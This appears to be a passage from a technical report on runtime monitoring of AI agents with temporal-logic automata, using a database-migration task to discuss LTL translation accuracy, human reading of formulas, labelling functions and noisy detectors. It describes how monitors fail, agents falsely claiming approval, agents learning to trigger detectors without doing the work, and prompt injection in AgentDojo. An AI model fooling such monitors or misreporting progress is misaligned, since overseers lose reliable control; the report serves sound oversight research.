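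Other recent studies report much better results. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) took 15 requirements from ordinary software documents and gave each to six models five times. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) used models small enough to run on a company's own machines. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned them into English, and asked models to recover the originals. "Few-shot" in the table means that the prompt included a few worked examples.

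| Study | Test set | System | Correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 fields | NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | The same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, few-shot | 15.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 112 spacecraft requirements | GPT-4o, no examples | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | GPT-4o inside their Req2LTL system | 88.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 70 common requirements | Qwen2.5-14B inside LTLGuard | 78.6% |
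| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements | Six models, few-shot, first attempt | 63% to 83% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 1,475 formulas over placeholders | Claude Opus 4.7, few-shot | 69.0% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Instructions to a robot | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests rather than from better models. GPT-4o without examples scored 43.8% on the spacecraft requirements and 8.3% on those of Quansah and Bonnah. The second test required the model to use event names from a supplied list, and the most common failure was a formula with names that weren't on it. Claude Opus 4.7 similarly lost 20 points when Bayat and colleagues replaced placeholders such as "prop_1" with the coloured regions of a robot's map.

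Accuracy figures also depend on how translations are scored. Many English sentences have several reasonable translations, and a test with one reference formula counts all but one of them as errors. For example, "After *p*, always *q*" might start at the same step as *p* or at the next one. On a set of 36 hard requirements, Andresel and colleagues scored 50.0% when they accepted only the expert's reading and 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible ones. Newcomb and Ochoa judged each formula by hand and used their own translations only as guides, which probably helps explain their high figures. Bayat and colleagues reviewed every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly, and the resulting rewrites changed 29.3% of all their paraphrases and raised the average score by about 10 points. Some of those paraphrases no doubt misstated the formula, but correcting only the sentences that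 every model failed can only raise scores.

The complexity of the formula has a large effect on translation accuracy. Bayat and colleagues found that, with the other measures held fixed, the odds of a correct translation were less than half as high when the smallest automaton for the formula was one standard deviation larger. The length of the English sentence made little difference. Ma and colleagues' system scored about 95% on short academic examples. Of those examples, 9.8% had two or more layers of nesting, compared with 63.2% of the spacecraft requirements. The formulas in the NeuroNL2LTL test were nested up to 22 layers deep.

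Newer models seem to be better. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by about seven points on the same few-shot test, and the general-purpose models that Quansah and Bonnah tested are considerably older than either. But none of these studies ran those older models and the newer ones on the same requirements, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 15% and 69% comes from better models.

With six states, the migration task is at the easy end of these test sets, but approvals are full of permissions and exceptions, which models handle badly even in short sentences. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of first attempts at it were correct. A typical formula permitted the override if neither condition held but didn't forbid it if one did. A model could make the same mistake with "the agent may delete the old database only after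 verification" by writing that deletion is permitted once verification has passed, which leaves the agent free to delete the database before then.

GPT-4o picked out 98.5% of the relevant events in the spacecraft requirements but often combined them wrongly, for instance by leaving out an "eventually" or treating "unless" as a simple "and not". Ma and colleagues therefore had it break each requirement into a tree of small parts, and a fixed program assembled the formula from the tree. This doubled its accuracy. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest, without having tested it, that supplying the list of events in advance would also help. For the migration task, that would mean giving the model the definitions of *b*, *m*, *v*, *n* and *d* and asking it only how they fit together.

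The spacecraft figures don't cover approvals with deadlines. Ma and colleagues dropped requirements such as "respond within 5 seconds" because the logic they used has no clock.

### Generating the automaton directly

A language model can also write the automaton directly, without writing a formula first. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward machines. It gives the model a written task and a picture of the environment. The model returns the states and transitions, Python code for the labelling functions, and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model then criticises the result and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.

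The paper lists every human intervention, and one is directly relevant to monitoring. In a task where the agent picks up a key to unlock a door, the generated machine had no transition for dropping the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added a transition back to the earlier state, with a penalty that cancelled the reward for picking the key up. An automaton for the migration task with no transition for undoing the migration has the same gap. Two other interventions concerned the rewards used in training. In one maze the rewards were too far apart, and in the robot-arm tasks their sizes led the agent to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A monitor has no rewards, so these faults wouldn't affect it.

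Nobody intervened in a further 1,000 tasks. A separate language model judged the automata, and larger generators produced correct ones more often. The judge had not written any of the automata, but it belonged to the same Qwen family as one of the strongest generators, and related models may well misread an instruction in the same way.

Training agents on the generated machines gave a more independent check, because the environment gives its own reward regardless of what the machine contains. The trained agents earned that reward, for example by mining a diamond in a Minecraft-like world. This is good evidence that the machines led to the right goal, but weaker evidence about prohibitions, because an agent can reach the diamond under a machine that forbids too little. $\varphi_1$ would pass such a test, since any agent that satisfies it migrates the records and notifies the customers.

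### How well people read temporal logic

Because the model's formula may be wrong, the obvious safeguard is to have the overseer read it. Researchers often call formal specifications interpretable but seldom test whether they are. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people other than the authors.

They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 boards from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's moves. For each board, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and lose, or no plan could meet it. A winning plan had to avoid the red players and bring the flag home, so the task covered both safety and liveness.

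Participants answered 45% ± 20% of the questions correctly (mean and standard deviation). Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. A specification that allows a loss has the same sort of error as $\varphi_1$, which permits a run it should exclude, so this is the error an overseer is most likely to miss.

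Participants were nearly as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. Familiarity with formal methods did improve accuracy, but only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28). Whether Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees made no significant difference. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time intervals, and participants had to reason about every possible plan. A six-state table should be easier, so the 45% may not carry over, but the bias towards "valid" could well do so.

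In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried training people through active learning, in which they practise on problems instead of only reading instructions. One group had no active learning, one had it, and one had it with feedback. Average accuracy was 65% ± 15%, up from the earlier 45%, but there was no significant difference between the three groups, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training.

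In surveys at Brown University, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) questioned students on a logic course and researchers who already knew temporal logic. When translating formulas into English, the two later student groups made errors in 23% and 24% of their answers and the researchers in 15%. When writing formulas, the same student groups got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Without a temporal operator, a formula applies only to the first step, so a rule written as $\neg d$ would forbid deletion only at step 1.

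People misread "until" in two ways. Half of the students in one round thought that "*x* until *y*" could hold even if *y* never happened. Others thought that *x* had to stop when *y* began. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) show this second reading beside the correct one in *Eventually, Understanding*, in slides about their tutoring software. Under it, "no deletion until verification" would require the agent to delete the old database as soon as verification passes. Confusing weak until with ordinary until is harmless in $\varphi_1$, because the milestones already require a verification. If the deletion rule stood alone, though, only the weak version would accept a run with no verification.

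*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended the surveys to LTLf and found mistakes even among experts.

Translating the formula back into English could help an overseer notice some mistakes, such as a missing "eventually". In the system of Bayat and colleagues, fixed rules turn each operator into a phrase, and the user has to confirm the resulting sentence before anything else happens. This wouldn't help with $\varphi_1$, because the back-translation would read roughly "*d* does not hold until *v* holds", which is what the overseer asked for. Neither sentence specifies which verification counts. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user confirmation to future work. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend showing formulas as timelines, but they didn't test the timelines on readers either, and the result on formats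 from Siu and colleagues is a reason to run that test.

Greenman and colleagues make a more promising suggestion in the 2022 paper. Some of their participants misread a formula about a light as meaning that it blinks for ever. The researchers think the error might have disappeared if the survey had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

### Tests to run before approval

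The overseer knows what should happen in a particular run, and software can work out exactly which runs a formula accepts. A sensible procedure therefore has the overseer judge runs and the software analyze the formulas.

**Satisfiability.** The first test is whether any run could satisfy the task. It should cover all the rules together, since rules that are satisfiable alone may contradict each other. Suppose a model turns "don't notify customers before verification" into "never notify customers". That conflicts with the milestone *n*, so the checker reports that the task is impossible. Andresel and colleagues describe a real case in which their system translated "no request shall be granted" as "no request ever occurs". The mistake was found because another rule required a request. In a different run, though, the model joined correct formulas with "or" instead of "and". The rules were contradictory,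 but the "or" made the combined formula satisfiable, so the checker missed the contradiction. $\varphi_1$ passes this test because *b, m, v, n* satisfies it.

**Triviality.** A formula that every run satisfies, such as "If the agent migrates the records, it eventually migrates them", requires nothing of the agent. Testing each rule separately catches trivial rules that a test of the combined formula could miss. $\varphi_1$ passes this test too, since an agent that does nothing violates it. The NeuroNL2LTL figures show that these two tests and a syntax check together let through most wrong formulas.

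**Sample traces.** The overseer reads some short runs, described in ordinary words, and says whether each would count as completing the task. Siu's participants readily agreed with what they were shown, so it's better to ask before revealing whether the automaton accepts the run, and to include plenty of bad runs.

| Trace | Overseer | $\varphi_1$ | Transition table |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b, m, v, n* | done | accepts | accepts |
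| *b, m, v, d, n* | done | accepts | accepts |
| *b, m, v* | not done | rejects | rejects |
| *b, v, m, n* | not done | rejects | rejects |
| *b, m, d, v, n* | not done | rejects | rejects |
| *v, b, m, d, v, n* | not done | **accepts** | rejects |

Most people would think of the first five traces, and $\varphi_1$ classifies all of them correctly. Only the last trace reveals the error. A few traces chosen by the person who wrote the formula will tend to miss whatever that person overlooked.

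**Near misses.** Software can choose better samples by making small changes to a run the overseer has already judged. For example, adding one event anywhere in the rejected run *b, m, d, v, n* gives 25 different runs. $\varphi_1$ accepts three of them, and the overseer needs to check only those. One, *b, m, v, d, v, n*, is fine because the agent verified the migration before deleting. In the other two, *v, b, m, d, v, n* and *b, v, m, d, v, n*, the extra verification comes before the migration. An overseer asked why an early check should make the deletion acceptable would probably see the problem at once. To find prohibitions that are too strict, the software should also change accepted runs by removing an event or swapping two neighbouring events. This test misses any error that shows up only after two or more changes.

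**Independent translations.** Two people, or a person and a model, translate the task separately, and a program searches for a trace on which the versions disagree. If the two automata differ on any trace, however long, the search will find one, which a set of samples can't guarantee. The overseer then has only that one trace to judge. Andresel and colleagues mention a similar tool, LLMon, which generates several readings of one requirement and shows the user traces that distinguish them.

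The program has to compare the meanings of formulas, not their wording. Of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested, GPT-5.2 had the best first-attempt accuracy but repeated the structure of its own formula least often, partly because it wrote the same requirement in different ways.

Agreement between translations is strong evidence only if the translations are independent. On the requirement about manual overrides, four of the six models were wrong in all five attempts, often with the same reversed "if". The thirty translations, by six models from four companies, would have looked like strong support for the wrong formula. Andresel and colleagues also found that changing one stored example in the prompt influenced the translation of similar sentences, so two models given the same examples aren't really independent. For a task with a few milestones, the best second version is probably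 a transition table that a person fills in by hand, because it doesn't start from the same English sentence.

All five tests assume that the list of events is complete. If the list has no event for deleting the backup, no trace will contain one, and the overseer will never see a run in which the backup is deleted. The tests also don't show whether the labelling function will recognise a real verification, or whether the overseer would be satisfied with every other aspect of a run that satisfies a correct formula.

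The overseer's verdicts are worth storing with the approval. If someone later edits the formula, a program can run the new version on the same traces in a fraction of a second and list every verdict that has changed.

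## Turning an agent's actions into events the automaton can read

The transition table sends the automaton from $q_2$ to $q_3$ on a *v*, but the labelling function is what tests whether a verification has passed. The automaton receives information about the servers, files and emails that the overseer cares about only through this function, so a wrong label can put even a perfect automaton in the wrong state.

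In a simulated world, a programmer can write an exact labelling function, because the program already stores the position of every coffee machine. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that outside simulations the function usually relies on sensors or trained classifiers and makes mistakes. An office agent is easier to follow than a robot with a camera, since most of its actions go through tools that return structured results. Engineers still have to choose what counts as evidence for each event, and they have three main sources.

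| Source | Example for *m* | What it covers | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on a tool call and its result | The migration tool ran on the customer database and returned no error | Whatever passes through the tools | Often under a millisecond | Misses work done by another route; accepts a tool's success code even if the tool skipped records |
| Check of the world's actual state | Count and compare the records on both servers | The result, whoever brought it about | A query, or hours for a full comparison; separate login details | Queries the wrong server or an out-of-date copy; tests too little |
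| Language model reading the transcript | "Have all the customer records moved?" | Anything in the text, including events with no fixed format | A model call for each check | Misreads the log; believes the agent's claims |

### Fixed tests on tool calls

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent on the first source. ContrAgent has a fixed set of tests, called interaction predicates. Some check the call itself, such as which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Others look for a pattern in the tool's result. The rest compare counts with limits, as described earlier. In the migration task, *m* could combine three of these tests: the agent called the migration tool, the source argument named the customer database, and the result contained "0 records failed".

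ContrAgent runs the tests on the call, permissions and counters before the tool executes, so it can still block the call. It runs the tests on the result when the tool returns, and adds the result to the record of the same action. A call and its result therefore make up one step of the trace.

The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, each with a written procedure. The procedures allow only some of the tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

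| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in emails and search results. ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so tests on tool calls could not detect them. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, it identified 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were right. Whether the records it missed were unsafe depended on the meaning of the text.

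On the fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, ContrAgent graded recorded customer-service runs. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Much of this was due to a single rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts and broke no rules on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields. ContrAgent checked only rules that can be decided from tool names, arguments and call order, not those that depend on facts in the customer database.

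Two of the three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, a company in this business, and ContrAgent began as a version of the company's open-source software. Outside replication would be welcome, especially of the comparison with a second model, because the choice of prompt could affect that result a lot.

A smaller experiment tests the labelling itself. ContrAgent caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench. When Xiao and colleagues replaced its most influential label, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, with the true value, it still caught only 75.4%. Nearly all the misses therefore came from gaps in the rules rather than misread events. This is encouraging, but ContrAgent assumes that software reports events accurately, and in a benchmark a tool that returns "success" has normally succeeded. A real migration tool might skip 400 malformed records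 and still return no error, and the test would then record an *m* that hadn't happened.

### When a command counts as an event

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to select an amusement park from a menu on a ticket website. The log recorded two successful clicks on the menu, but every attempt to select the park failed, and the page never changed to the right one. This was common, as 34.2% of all the agent's actions were valid but left the page unchanged. A labelling function that counted every successful click as progress would have been wrong about a third of the time.

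Required events should therefore count only when there is evidence of the result. A prohibited event should count as soon as the agent attempts it, because once there is evidence that the old database has gone, it is too late to stop the deletion. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, makes this distinction in a monitor for an agent that responds to computer incidents. An approval or a saved checkpoint counts when it is complete, while a risky repair or an outgoing report counts on the attempt, with the call on hold until the monitor returns a verdict. For the migration task, *b*, *m*, *v* and *n* would count on completion and *d* on the attempt.

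If the agent tries to delete the old database in $q_1$ and the monitor stops it, the database is still there, but an automaton that has read the *d* stays in X permanently. As Ferrando notes, a monitor that blocks every violation would then reject all later requests, including safe ones. To avoid this, the monitor looks up the next state without moving the automaton to it. If the table gives X, the monitor blocks the call, leaves the automaton in $q_1$, and records the attempt in a separate log for the overseer. ContrAgent similarly removes a blocked call from the trace.

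Sometimes the transcript records an attempt but no result. If the connection drops during the migration, the tool may have finished or stopped halfway, and the only way to find out is to query the new server.

### Independent evidence

The agent's own claims shouldn't count as evidence, just as they didn't when Zhang and colleagues required receipts. In one of Ferrando's tests, the agent needed approval before sending a report, and it claimed in the request itself that it had approval. The labelling function ignored the claim because it accepted only a completed call to the approval tool.

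Evidence from outside the agent can also be wrong. In another test, a report contained a secret key but came with a label marking it as clean. The monitor that tracked the order of events received only the label and let the report through, but a second monitor that read the report's text blocked it. Across 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, and together they blocked all six. The cases were constructed, so the counts don't predict how often either monitor would fail in practice.

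The same reasoning applies to *v*. If the agent wrote the comparison script, a result of "all records match" is not much more reliable than the agent's own word, even though it comes from a tool. It would be safer for the overseer's team to write the script and for the monitor to run it with read-only access to both databases.

The labelling function also mustn't discard details that matter. Ferrando's exact condition is that if two runs look the same to the monitor, the correct answer must be the same for both. In a test of this condition, the agent got approval for one incident and then tried to report on another. When the labels left out the incident number, the monitor allowed the report. When they instead left out approvals given in a different part of the system, it blocked both of the legitimate reports in the test. For the same reason, a job with two databases needs events that name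 the database.

### Language models as event detectors

Some events have no reliable fixed test. If *n* requires an email that clearly explains the move, a delivery receipt is not enough, so a person or a model has to read the email. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use language models to label the events and a logical formula to track their order.

In the web agents of Aghzal and colleagues, a language model divides a task into subgoals, then works on each through clicks, typing and searches. After each subgoal, a checker, also a language model, receives the task, the subgoal, the current page and the history of actions. It must give a short explanation, then answer YES or NO to whether the subgoal's intended effects hold. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent makes a new plan.

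The researchers reviewed 50 of these checks by hand and agreed with 41, or 82%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. If a checker is right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all four milestones of the migration task correctly in only 45% of runs. The checker was GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025 that also ran the main agent. Current models would probably do better. In one version of the prompt, the history included the agent's stated reasons and its description of each action, so the checker was partly reading the agent's own account of what it did.

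The study's main finding is that agents plan better than they act. Even when people wrote the subgoals, the agent completed all of them in only 38.5% of plans. That figure comes from the same checker, so it is equally uncertain.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the detector for *v* fires wrongly on 2% of steps, and the agent spends 30 steps in $q_2$ fixing the comparison script. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false *v* is

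$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

A single false *v* moves the automaton to $q_3$, and it cannot return to an earlier state. The monitor will then allow the agent to delete the old database, although nobody has verified the new one. If the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting *v* at each step, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false *v* over 300 steps is 99.8%. To keep that chance below 1% over 30 steps, the detector must fire wrongly no more than about once in 3,000 steps.

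Missed events add up over milestones instead of steps. If each detector misses 5% of real events, the chance of missing at least one of the four milestones is

$$1 - 0.95^{4} \approx 0.19$$

A single missed event can keep the automaton from registering later ones. If the detector misses the migration, the automaton stays in $q_1$, where *v* and *n* don't change the state. The agent may have finished the job, but the monitor shows the same state as for an agent that made a backup and then got stuck. An overseer who believes the monitor might order a second migration and duplicate every customer in the database.

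Li and colleagues call tracking "naive" when it treats each detection as fact, because an early error carries over into all later states. In their example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It digs in a cell it considers 60% likely to hold gold. If the labelling function records that as gold, the robot heads for the depot even if it dug up pyrite.

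Training makes this worse. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found that agents trained with naive tracking tended to exploit the errors in their own event model, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. An agent that has finished training gets no reward for fooling the monitor, but if developers later train it on the monitor's verdicts, they could teach it to set off the detector for *v* without verifying anything.

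### Keeping a probability for each state

The alternative is to record how likely each state is. This starts with the probability that an event really occurred when its detector fires, which can be surprisingly low for rare events. Suppose one step in 30 is a real verification, and the detector catches 95% of those and fires wrongly on 2% of other steps. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(v \mid \text{detector fires}) = \frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{30}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{30} + 0.02 \times \frac{29}{30}} \approx 0.62$$

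*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only two of the 108 squares on the map have a coffee machine. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot is on one of those two squares is therefore only 0.65.

Let $B_t(q)$ be the probability that the automaton is in state $q$ before a step, and $P_t(e)$ the probability that event $e$ occurred at that step, with "none" counting as one of the possible events. The new probability of each state is

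$$B_{t+1}(q) = \sum_{q'} B_t(q') \sum_{e\,:\,\delta(q',e)=q} P_t(e)$$

In words, the monitor takes every state the automaton might have been in and every event that might have occurred, follows the transition table, and adds up the probabilities that lead to the same place. Suppose it is 95% sure that the migration succeeded, and then the detector for *v* fires:

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
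| $q_1$ (backed up) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $q_2$ (migrated) | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.38 ≈ 0.36 |
| $q_3$ (verified) | 0 | 0.95 × 0.62 ≈ 0.59 |

If the agent now asks to delete the old database, an ordinary automaton allows it because it is in $q_3$. A monitor that tracks probabilities can calculate a 41% chance that the deletion would lead to X. The overseer can set different thresholds for different actions, for example 99% certainty of being in $q_3$ before a deletion and 90% before the emails go out. Further verifications could raise the probability of $q_3$ to 95% at most, because the remaining 5% comes from doubt about the migration, and a *v* does not move the automaton out of $q_1$.

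The rule treats every label as new evidence, which is often wrong. When Parac and colleagues' robot stays on the same square and its sensor gives the same reading three times, the probability that it has the coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. A monitor that queries the same language model about the same log three times would have the same problem. Li and colleagues handle correlated errors by training a neural network to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history, but the training requires correct labels, so a company would need an archive of past runs labelled by hand.

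### What Prob-IRM adds

Parac and colleagues use this update rule in Prob-IRM, which trains an agent without a hand-written reward machine and so has to learn the machine too. Each step of a recorded run has a probability for every event. From these probabilities, Prob-IRM samples ten versions of the run in which each event either occurs or doesn't, so a likely event appears in most versions and an unlikely one in only a few. A logic-learning program then looks for a small machine that explains most of the samples. It may leave rare samples unexplained if covering them would make the machine too complicated. When the machine's predictions about how runs end become too inaccurate, Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

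The experiments used a grid of offices and a continuous world of moving coloured balls, with "sensor confidence" of 100%, 90% and 80%. This is the probability that an event is real when the sensor reports it, and it can be lower than the sensor's accuracy. With two coffee machines on 108 squares, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach 80% confidence. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task with no fixed first event, where two sensors were noisy.

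Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a correct, handwritten machine on nearly every task, but took longer to train. It did worse than them at 80% confidence on the hardest office task, which required visiting four places in order. An earlier method that treated detections as facts did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. In a separate test on longer sequences at 80% confidence, Prob-IRM handled three places, began to fail at four and did very badly at five.

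That last limit matters less for monitoring, which uses an automaton the overseer has already approved instead of learning one. The handwritten machines are the closer comparison. When all three relevant sensors were noisy, each step added a small probability that the task was already complete. These probabilities built up until some runs ended too early, and Prob-IRM's learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. The migration monitor would accumulate error in the same way. With the figures above, a step on which the detector for *v* doesn't fire still has a 0.18% chance of being a missed verification. After 300 such steps in $q_2$, the rule gives a 41% probability that the automaton has reached $q_3$.

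Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. A monitor doesn't have this information, since its purpose is to determine whether the task is complete.

Parac and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of counting an event as real when its probability exceeds a threshold. At 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent learned nothing.

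### Confirmation and re-checking

For a task with four milestones, better evidence at the important moments may help more than careful arithmetic on poor evidence. A confirmation rule, for example, could count *v* only if two detectors agree. If each detector fires wrongly on 2% of steps and their errors are independent, both fire wrongly together on 0.04% of steps, and the chance of a false advance over 30 steps falls from 45% to 1.2%. But each detector also misses 5% of real events, so requiring agreement at every milestone raises the chance of missing at least one from 19% to 34%. The rule also requires detectors with independent errors, such as a tool's exit code and a count of the records on the new server, which probably fail for different reasons, rather than two readings of the same log.

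A fast detector can also trigger a slow one. Comparing every record after each step would take far too long, so the monitor can run the comparison only when the fast detector for *v* fires. Then 30 steps in $q_2$ will cause 0.6 unnecessary comparisons on average, and a false advance requires the full comparison to be wrong as well. This doesn't help with missed events, so the monitor should also check for the next milestone directly when the automaton has stayed in one state for unusually long.

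Before a deletion or a mass email, the monitor should also re-check the earlier milestones: that the backup still opens, that the records are still on the new server, and that they still match. An accurate check can still produce an event that doesn't reflect real progress, as when two empty tables match. If the records have disappeared since the migration, the re-check can supply the event *r*, which returns the automaton to $q_1$ if its writer included that arrow.

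If the records were never there, the earlier *m* was a labelling error, and the fix is to correct the label and run the whole trace through the table again. Restarting the automaton from $q_0$ would also lose the record of the backup, and Ferrando warns that resetting a monitor can erase history that later decisions depend on. Replaying the trace takes almost no time, but it requires the monitor to have stored the evidence for each label as well as the current state.

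## Following the task's state while the agent works

If the events are reliable, a monitor can look up the automaton's state after every step. But most overseers won't know what "$q_1$" means. They want to know whether the task is done, has become impossible, or could still succeed or fail.

Testing only whether the trace so far satisfies the task would not distinguish an unfinished task from one that can no longer succeed. For the migration task, the test would return "no" at every step until the agent notifies the customers, and it would also return "no" after a premature deletion, which makes success impossible. An anticipatory monitor also checks how the run could continue, so it can report failure as soon as no continuation can satisfy the task.

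### The four verdicts

*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts from runtime verification, which checks systems while they run. A continuation here is any finite sequence of further events.

| Verdict | Trace so far | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | satisfies the task | all of them satisfy it too |
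| Currently satisfied | satisfies the task | at least one does not |
| Currently violated | does not satisfy the task | at least one does |
| Permanently violated | does not satisfy the task | none does |

Exactly one verdict applies after each step, and it depends only on the automaton's state. Let $F$ be the set of accepting states and $R(q)$ the set of states reachable from $q$, including $q$ itself. Then

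$$
\text{verdict}(q) = \begin{cases}
\text{permanently satisfied} & \text{if } R(q) \subseteq F \\
\text{currently satisfied} & \text{if } q \in F \text{ but } R(q) \not\subseteq F \\
\text{currently violated} & \text{if } q \notin F \text{ but } R(q) \cap F \neq \emptyset \\
\text{permanently violated} & \text{if } R(q) \cap F = \emptyset
\end{cases}
$$

A program can compute all the verdicts before the run starts. In the migration task, $q_0$ to $q_3$ are currently violated, because the remaining milestones lead from each of them to $q_4$. The accepting state $q_4$ is permanently satisfied, because every cell in its row is $q_4$. The dead state X is permanently violated.

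"Permanently" applies only within the automaton, whose state won't change if the records are later lost unless its writer included an event *r* for undoing the migration. If an arrow on *r* led from $q_4$ back to $q_1$, $q_4$ would be only currently satisfied.

The migration task never produces the verdict "currently satisfied", but a rule such as "every deletion is eventually logged" does. With $l$ for writing a log entry, the rule is $\mathbf{G}(d \to \mathbf{F}\,l)$, and its automaton has two states:

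| State | After *d* | After *l* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion waiting for an entry (accepting) | moves to the other state | stays | currently satisfied |
| A deletion waiting for an entry | stays | moves to the other state | currently violated |

Neither verdict is ever permanent, since the agent can always delete something else and can always write a missing entry later. (One entry covers any number of earlier deletions. Requiring a separate entry for each would take a counter.)

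When the run ends, no continuations remain, so the current verdict becomes final. The agent that copied its backup failed the task when it closed the job in $q_1$. The monitor therefore needs a reliable signal that the job has ended.

Winkler and colleagues point out that a pure safety rule can never be currently violated, because breaking it is final. The ban on deletion before verification is such a rule and starts out currently satisfied, while the task as a whole starts out currently violated.

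### Why "currently violated" does not reveal a stall

In the opening example, two agents share a state and a verdict after the migration tool fails, even though one converts the dates and the other only copies the backup.

| Steps since the failure | Agent repairing the dates | Agent copying the backup | State of both | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the rejected format in the error message | Copies the backup to a second location | $q_1$ | currently violated |
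| 2 | Converts a sample of the dates | Confirms that the copy opens | $q_1$ | currently violated |
| 3 | Converts the rest | Copies the backup to a third location | $q_1$ | currently violated |

If the first agent then completes the migration, its state changes to $q_2$, but its verdict is still "currently violated". Even a run that is going well gets this verdict at every step until the customers have their emails, so "not finished" would be a better label on an overseer's screen.

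Waiting longer doesn't distinguish the two agents either. Even if the second made copies for a week, the table would still contain a path from $q_1$ through *m*, *v* and *n* to $q_4$, whether or not the agent could follow it. If someone has permanently switched off the new server, no migration can happen, yet the verdict remains "currently violated".

Winkler and colleagues describe a similar failure with numbers. Suppose a counter must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If it jumps from 0 to 3, it can no longer equal 2. But an automaton that reads only the events "the counter rose" and "the counter equals 2" still has a path to an accepting state, so it reports "currently violated" when the right verdict is "permanently violated". The monitor needs the counter's actual value. A monitor for the migration task also needs information about the servers, which the distance to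 completion reflects, or at least a time limit that triggers an alarm when the state stops changing.

### Progression

A monitor can reach the same verdicts without an automaton by rewriting the formula after each step so that it states only what remains to be done. This is progression. Write $\varphi^+$ for the progressed form of $\varphi$ and $\vee$ for "or". The main rules are:

| Part of the formula | What it becomes after a step |
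|---|---|
| an event $p$ | true if $p$ occurred at this step, otherwise false |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi^+ \vee \mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi^+ \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi^+ \vee (\varphi^+ \wedge (\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi))$ |

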